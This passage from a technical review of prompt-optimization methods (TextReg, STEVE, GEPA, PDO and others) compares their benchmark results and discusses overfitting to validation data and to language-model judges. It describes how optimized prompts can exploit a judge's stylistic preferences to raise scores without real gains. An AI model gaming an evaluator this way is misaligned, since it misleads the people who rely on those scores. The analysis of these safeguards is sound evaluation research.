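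For long outputs, DSPy advises developers to write a metric that checks several properties, possibly with feedback from a language model, and to start simple and revise it. This can limit overfitting to the judge if a program or an answer key measures some of the properties, because wording that raises the judge's scores won't raise those measurements. It protects much less if one judge scores all the properties.

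OPRO sets aside no validation set by default, but researchers who use TextGrad often add one and revert to the old prompt if a rewrite scores lower on it. This protects against some overfitting to the data, but if a judge supplies the validation score, a rewrite that exploits the judge will pass.

### TextReg: keeping narrow rules out of the prompt

Other safeguards include minimal edits, tests on separate topics, separate feedback for each criterion, fixed checks on edits, and cases that no honest system can pass. TextReg, published in May 2026, is instead designed to keep a prompt from accumulating rules that apply to only a few inputs. In a counting task, "count tomatoes as vegetables" is such a rule, while "list each item before counting" applies broadly.

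Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, define a prompt's inefficiency as:

I(p) = C(p) × (1 − s(p))

C(p) is the prompt's length in tokens, and s(p) is the average scope of its rules. A rule's scope ranges from 0, if it is relevant to no inputs, to 1, if it is relevant to all of them. A 200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.75 has an inefficiency of 50. If it grows to 400 tokens and its average scope falls to 0.5, its inefficiency rises to 200.

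TextReg never calculates this number, because scope is a matter of meaning that it can't measure directly. It approximates the idea by adding three steps to a TextGrad-style loop:

1. A language model sorts each piece of criticism into a general rule, a patch for one case, or a comment on style. TextReg keeps only the general rules. It also keeps a list of accepted rules and treats one that recurs as more likely to be general.
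2. TextReg compares the last two versions of the prompt. If the newer one is more than 20% longer, it asks for compression. If a language model finds that the rules have become narrower, it asks for broader ones.
3. A language model rewrites the prompt. The criticism determines what has to change, and the requests from step 2 influence how the model words the change.

To test this, Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on versions with five and seven. Unlike an ordinary held-out test, this one used puzzles that were harder than the training puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B answered the training questions, GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the prompts, and four other small models answered the test questions. The table shows average accuracy across those four models. The averages for the ordinary step-by-step prompt are calculated from the published results.

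| Test puzzles | Step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad with more model calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Tracking shuffled objects, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Tracking shuffled objects, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

On logical deduction, TextGrad's prompts did worse than the ordinary prompt. TextReg avoided this, but it used 174 calls to GPT-4o per run, to TextGrad's 84. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad 180 calls, which it used to choose among eight rewrites at each step, TextReg's average lead fell from 7.0 points to 2.3. The extra calls closed about two-thirds of the gap in this comparison, although Fu and colleagues conclude that extra calls can't explain the gains.

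TextReg's prompts also scored about two points lower than TextGrad's on new puzzles of the original three-object kind. A developer whose inputs will closely resemble the training examples might therefore prefer TextGrad's prompts.

### A simpler rule did almost as well

In the same paper, Fu and colleagues also optimized prompts on GSM8K and tested them on two other sets of maths problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. The prompt almost never changed under the strict reverting rule, so in the main experiment they accepted a rewrite as long as validation accuracy didn't fall by more than 1%. When they repeated the experiment with the strict rule, they accepted between zero and three of the 12 rewrites.

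The table compares the two, again averaged over four models. The averages for the tolerant rule are calculated from the published results. REVOLVE is a variant of TextGrad that tracks how the model's responses change between rounds.

| Method | SVAMP, tolerant rule | SVAMP, strict rule | MultiArith, tolerant rule | MultiArith, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 86.8% | 93.3% | 96.4% |
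| REVOLVE | 86.2% | 86.9% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| TextReg | 87.0% | 87.2% | 95.7% | 97.1% |

All three methods did better with the strict rule, and TextReg's lead over TextGrad shrank to less than one point on both sets. The ordinary step-by-step prompt already scored 87.4% on SVAMP and 95.6% on MultiArith, so there was little to gain from changing it. Fu and colleagues point out that the methods ranked the same, but the more useful result for a developer is that the strict rule closed most of the gap between TextGrad and TextReg without TextReg's extra steps.

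A rule that rejects any drop in score can also block useful changes, especially when the validation set is small enough for a good rewrite to score lower by chance. But if the rule allows small drops and the program compares each rewrite only with the version just before it, 12 small drops in a row can add up to a large one.

### Would TextReg stop a prompt from exploiting a judge?

Fu and colleagues did use a judge in one test, where GPT-4o checked whether a generated sentence included all the given concepts and read fluently. Sentences written with the starting prompt passed 87% of the time, compared with 83% for TextGrad's prompt, 84% for REVOLVE's and 88% for TextReg's. TextReg's one-point gain over the starting prompt is too small to mean much. GPT-4o also wrote the criticism and the new prompts, and there are no human ratings to compare with its verdicts, so we can't tell from this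 test whether TextReg prevents overfitting to the judge.

TextReg could make some judge overfitting more likely. In Wahi's contract reviews, the introduction full of standard terms applied to every contract, so it was a broad rule. If the judge's feedback repeatedly called for those terms, TextReg would treat the request as more general. The filter for stylistic criticism might remove it, but only if a language model classified the professional vocabulary as style.

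### STEVE: checking what a rewrite breaks

*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) deals with a different weakness in TextGrad. A rewrite that corrects the model's answers to difficult questions can make it worse at easy ones. *STEVE* describes a prompt whose accuracy rose from 74.1% to 88.9% and then fell to 73.2% after 12 rounds of corrections, when the prompt was over 1,000 tokens long. Another prompt, for general yes-or-no questions, ended up with instructions on whether television specials and spin-offs count as projects.

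STEVE first saves the training questions that the starting prompt answers correctly. Each round then works like this:

1. STEVE picks four training questions that the current prompt gets wrong.
2. One language model criticises the four answers together, and another writes three new prompts.
3. STEVE runs each new prompt on the four failed questions and on 20 questions drawn at random from the saved ones.
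4. It calculates a score for each new prompt, which is the improvement on the failed questions minus λ times any fall in accuracy on the saved ones.
5. It accepts the new prompt with the highest score if that score is above zero, and otherwise keeps the current prompt.

The penalty λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 each round, which makes STEVE more conservative. After 12 rounds, STEVE returns the version that did best on a separate validation set.

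The penalty is lower than it needs to be for an accurate prompt. Suppose the current accuracy is a, and a rewrite fixes a share x of the wrong answers and spoils a share y of the right ones. Overall accuracy then changes by:

(1 − a)x − ay

A rewrite raises accuracy only if the share of failed questions it fixes is more than a/(1 − a) times the share of correctly answered questions it spoils, where a is the current prompt's accuracy. On the object-counting task, the starting prompt was right 77.9% of the time, so that ratio is 3.5. STEVE's score multiplies the spoiled share by a smaller weight, λ, which is 1.5 in the first round and 2.6 in the last. A first rewrite that fixed one of the four failed questions and spoiled three of the 20 saved questions the prompt had answered correctly would score 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.025, so STEVE could accept it. If those shares held for the whole task,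 accuracy would fall by about six points. The final choice on the validation set limits the damage because STEVE can still return an earlier version.

### Did the check help?

Xu and colleagues tested STEVE on ten reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and three newer models were each tested as the optimizer. Accuracy rose by more than 15 points on average from the starting prompt, and was 3.5 points higher than with REVOLVE. The table shows three of the tasks, with GPT-4o as the optimizer. Two of its rows show results with part of STEVE removed or changed.

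| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| TextGrad | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Criticism of correct answers only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| STEVE without the check on saved questions | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Full STEVE | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

Criticising correct answers either didn't help or did slight harm, probably because the criticising model had to find faults that weren't there. The check on saved questions added between 1.7 and 3.5 points. Each test had only 100 questions, so the gain was about two to four questions, though the figures are averages over three runs.

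Another result makes the benefit of the check less certain. On object counting, Xu and colleagues varied the number of saved questions in each check. Accuracy was 92.0% with five, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40. The 4.7-point drop from 20 questions to 40 is larger than the 3.5 points that the check appeared to add. A larger check is more reliable, so it should not have erased the benefit. It may have been too strict and blocked useful rewrites, or the differences may mostly be chance.

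The team also tested STEVE with newer models, using GPT-5.4-mini to answer and GPT-5.4 to optimize. Accuracy rose from 18% to 52% on a harder object-counting test, compared with 44% for TextGrad, and from 24% to 44% on a test about geometric shapes, compared with 34% for TextGrad. STEVE's lead was much smaller on the two largest test sets, at 0.1 points on 1,009 maths problems and 0.5 points on 800 programming problems.

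All of these experiments compare answers with a key or use a similar objective check, so they concern data overfitting. STEVE's first step could cause trouble if a judge were the metric, because the failed questions would include good answers that the judge had wrongly rejected, and STEVE would concentrate on changing them. For example, Wahi's judge failed a valid explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, and STEVE would select such a case. The check on saved questions wouldn't help, because adding the phrase would be unlikely to make the same judge reject answers it had already accepted.

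### How much validation does a search need?

GEPA fully validates every promising candidate, so long searches require a lot of computation. Zhou and Cheng (October 2026) propose building a large pool of prompts first and validating only some of them.

The method builds a pool of 100 prompts. In each round, the program runs up to five existing prompts on 15 training questions each. It forms five groups of three questions from each prompt's answers, with at least one mistake in every group. A language model reads each group and writes a revised prompt, which joins the pool if it scores higher than the old one on the same three questions. A new prompt can be revised further without any full validation.

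Once the pool is complete, the program fully validates 20 of the prompts and returns the best. One version validates the starting prompt and 19 others picked at random. A second version trains a small neural network to predict a prompt's score from its text, and picks prompts that have a high predicted score or differ from those already validated.

Zhou and Cheng compared both versions with GEPA and MIPROv2 on five benchmarks, all scored by answer keys or programs. GEPA had a budget of 30 full validations. The table gives average test scores.

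| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 19.4% | 41.4% |
| MIPROv2 | 22.6% | 40.9% |
| GEPA | 21.3% | 43.0% |
| Pool of 100, random choice | 22.0% | 45.2% |
| Pool of 100, predicted choice | 22.8% | 45.7% |

On average, 20 validations matched or beat GEPA's 30. The two versions each won five of their ten direct comparisons, which suggests that having a large pool mattered more than choosing cleverly from it. Zhou and Cheng note that they didn't give the methods equal total budgets, and building the pool takes many model calls.

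Choosing prompts with a validation set also didn't guarantee improvement on the test set. GEPA finished below the starting prompt in five of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The random version did so in two, even though it returns a new prompt only if that prompt scores higher than the starting one on the validation set. Neither of those two drops involved a judge. The larger, from 31.0% to 28.1%, was with Llama on IFBench, where the training and validation questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

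Validating fewer candidate prompts saves computing but does little to reduce the luck in the winner's score. With 300 validation questions and an accuracy near 50%, chance typically moves a prompt's score by about 2.9 points. If all the candidates were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best of 30 would score about 5.9 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 5.4. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the error for the best of 20 to about 3.8 points. The real figures should be lower, since the scores of related prompts are correlated. A developer worried about data overfitting would therefore do better to use the saved computing for a larger validation set or a held-out test.

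### Optimizing with only a judge

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, describe Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO), a simple label-free optimizer from 2025. In each round, a model answers three questions using the current prompt, and a language model reads the results and proposes a revision. The model then answers the same questions using the revised prompt, and a judge compares the two sets of answers three times in random order. The revision replaces the current prompt if it wins a majority of the votes.

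A single unlucky vote can make SPO permanently discard a good prompt. Wu and colleagues' Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) keeps many prompts as candidates and records how often each one has beaten each of the others. It ranks prompts by the number of opponents they beat more than half the time.

PDO can't afford to compare every pair thoroughly, so it concentrates on comparisons that could change the ranking:

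1. For each pair, PDO represents its uncertainty about the true win rate as a probability distribution. If prompt i has beaten prompt j in w duels and lost l, this is the Beta(w + 1, l + 1) distribution.
2. Among the prompts that could still be the best, PDO draws a random win rate from each distribution and picks the prompt that beats the most opponents in these draws.
3. From the opponents that this prompt hasn't clearly beaten, PDO uses a second set of draws to pick the one most likely to win.
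4. The judge compares answers from the two prompts on a batch of questions, and PDO updates their records.

A prompt that has won three of four duels against another comes out ahead in about 81% of random draws. After 30 wins in 40 duels, it comes out ahead in almost every draw, so PDO stops comparing that pair. In the main experiments, PDO also dropped its ten weakest prompts after rounds 10 and 20 and replaced them with new versions of the best ones.

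This design reduces the harm from random errors in a judge. It doesn't correct a consistent bias, because more duels only give PDO a more certain estimate of which prompts the judge prefers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that PDO optimizes for the judge's assessment of quality and may favour the judge's preferred styles.

### What an answer key showed about PDO

Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with Llama 3.3 as the judge. The search never used the correct answers, so accuracy was an independent measure. PDO's prompts had the highest accuracy of any label-free method on 13 tasks and were more accurate than no added prompt on 14. On a task about who is lying, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 94.2%. Optimizing against a judge can therefore produce real gains, at least where answers are clearly right or wrong. The results don't include the rise in the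 judge's own scores, so readers can't tell how much of a judged gain was real.

The benefit depended on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. When two prompts gave different answers, Llama 3.3 picked the right one 85% of the time on the lying task but only 59% on a task about geometric shapes. On the shapes task, PDO's choice was 59.8% accurate, while choosing from the same pools with an answer key would have given 71.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the right answer on that task 87% of the time, and PDO found better prompts when Claude was the judge.

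PDO has another safeguard for cases where both prompts give the same answer and the judge has to compare their reasoning, which gives style more influence. Wu and colleagues tried counting such a verdict as 0.7 of a win for the preferred prompt and 0.3 for the other, instead of one and zero. On tasks where the judge was less reliable at assessing reasoning, this often led PDO to prompts with higher true accuracy. It is one of the few safeguards aimed at a judge's weaknesses that a team has checked against an answer key.

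### Re-scoring by other judges

For open-ended questions, Wu and colleagues used MS MARCO, a set of real search queries with answers written by people. Llama 3.3 guided the prompt optimization by comparing outputs without access to those answers. It then gave the final scores, from 1 to 5, by comparing outputs with the human-written answers. Access to these answers should make the final scores more reliable, but the same model could still give higher scores to the style it had selected.

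To check this, Wu and colleagues randomly picked ten of PDO's prompts and ten of SPO's from the MS MARCO questions that ask for a description. They kept the outputs fixed and had four other models score them against the human-written answers.

| Judge | PDO | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
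| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO stayed ahead with every judge, and its average lead with the four new ones was 0.15. This is good evidence that its lead over SPO doesn't come only from using Llama 3.3 as the judge, although the new judges could share some of Llama's preferences. Keeping the outputs fixed was sensible because any change in the scores must then come from the judge.

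However, both methods had optimized their prompts against a judge, so the comparison can't show how much either one improved on its starting prompt. If judge overfitting had added 0.30 to both scores, the difference would still be 0.18. To measure the gains, the new judges would also have to score outputs from the starting prompts. If PDO's lead over its starting prompt were much smaller with the new judges than with Llama 3.3, that would be evidence of judge overfitting.

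The small human study has the same limitation. Wu and colleagues selected 20 questions, five from each of four MS MARCO categories, on which Llama 3.3 had given the PDO and SPO outputs different scores. Ten graduate students who weren't among the paper's authors read both outputs without knowing which method had produced each, and picked the better one. On average, 87% of the students agreed with Llama's ranking of the pair.

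That figure is more informative than most measurements of agreement between judges and people, because the outputs came from prompts that had already been optimized. But the students checked Llama's final scores, which used the human-written answers, not the verdicts that had guided the search. The study also left out every question where Llama scored the two outputs equally, so it couldn't reveal differences that people noticed and Llama missed. Asking the same students to compare PDO's outputs with those from its starting prompt would have tested the gain directly.
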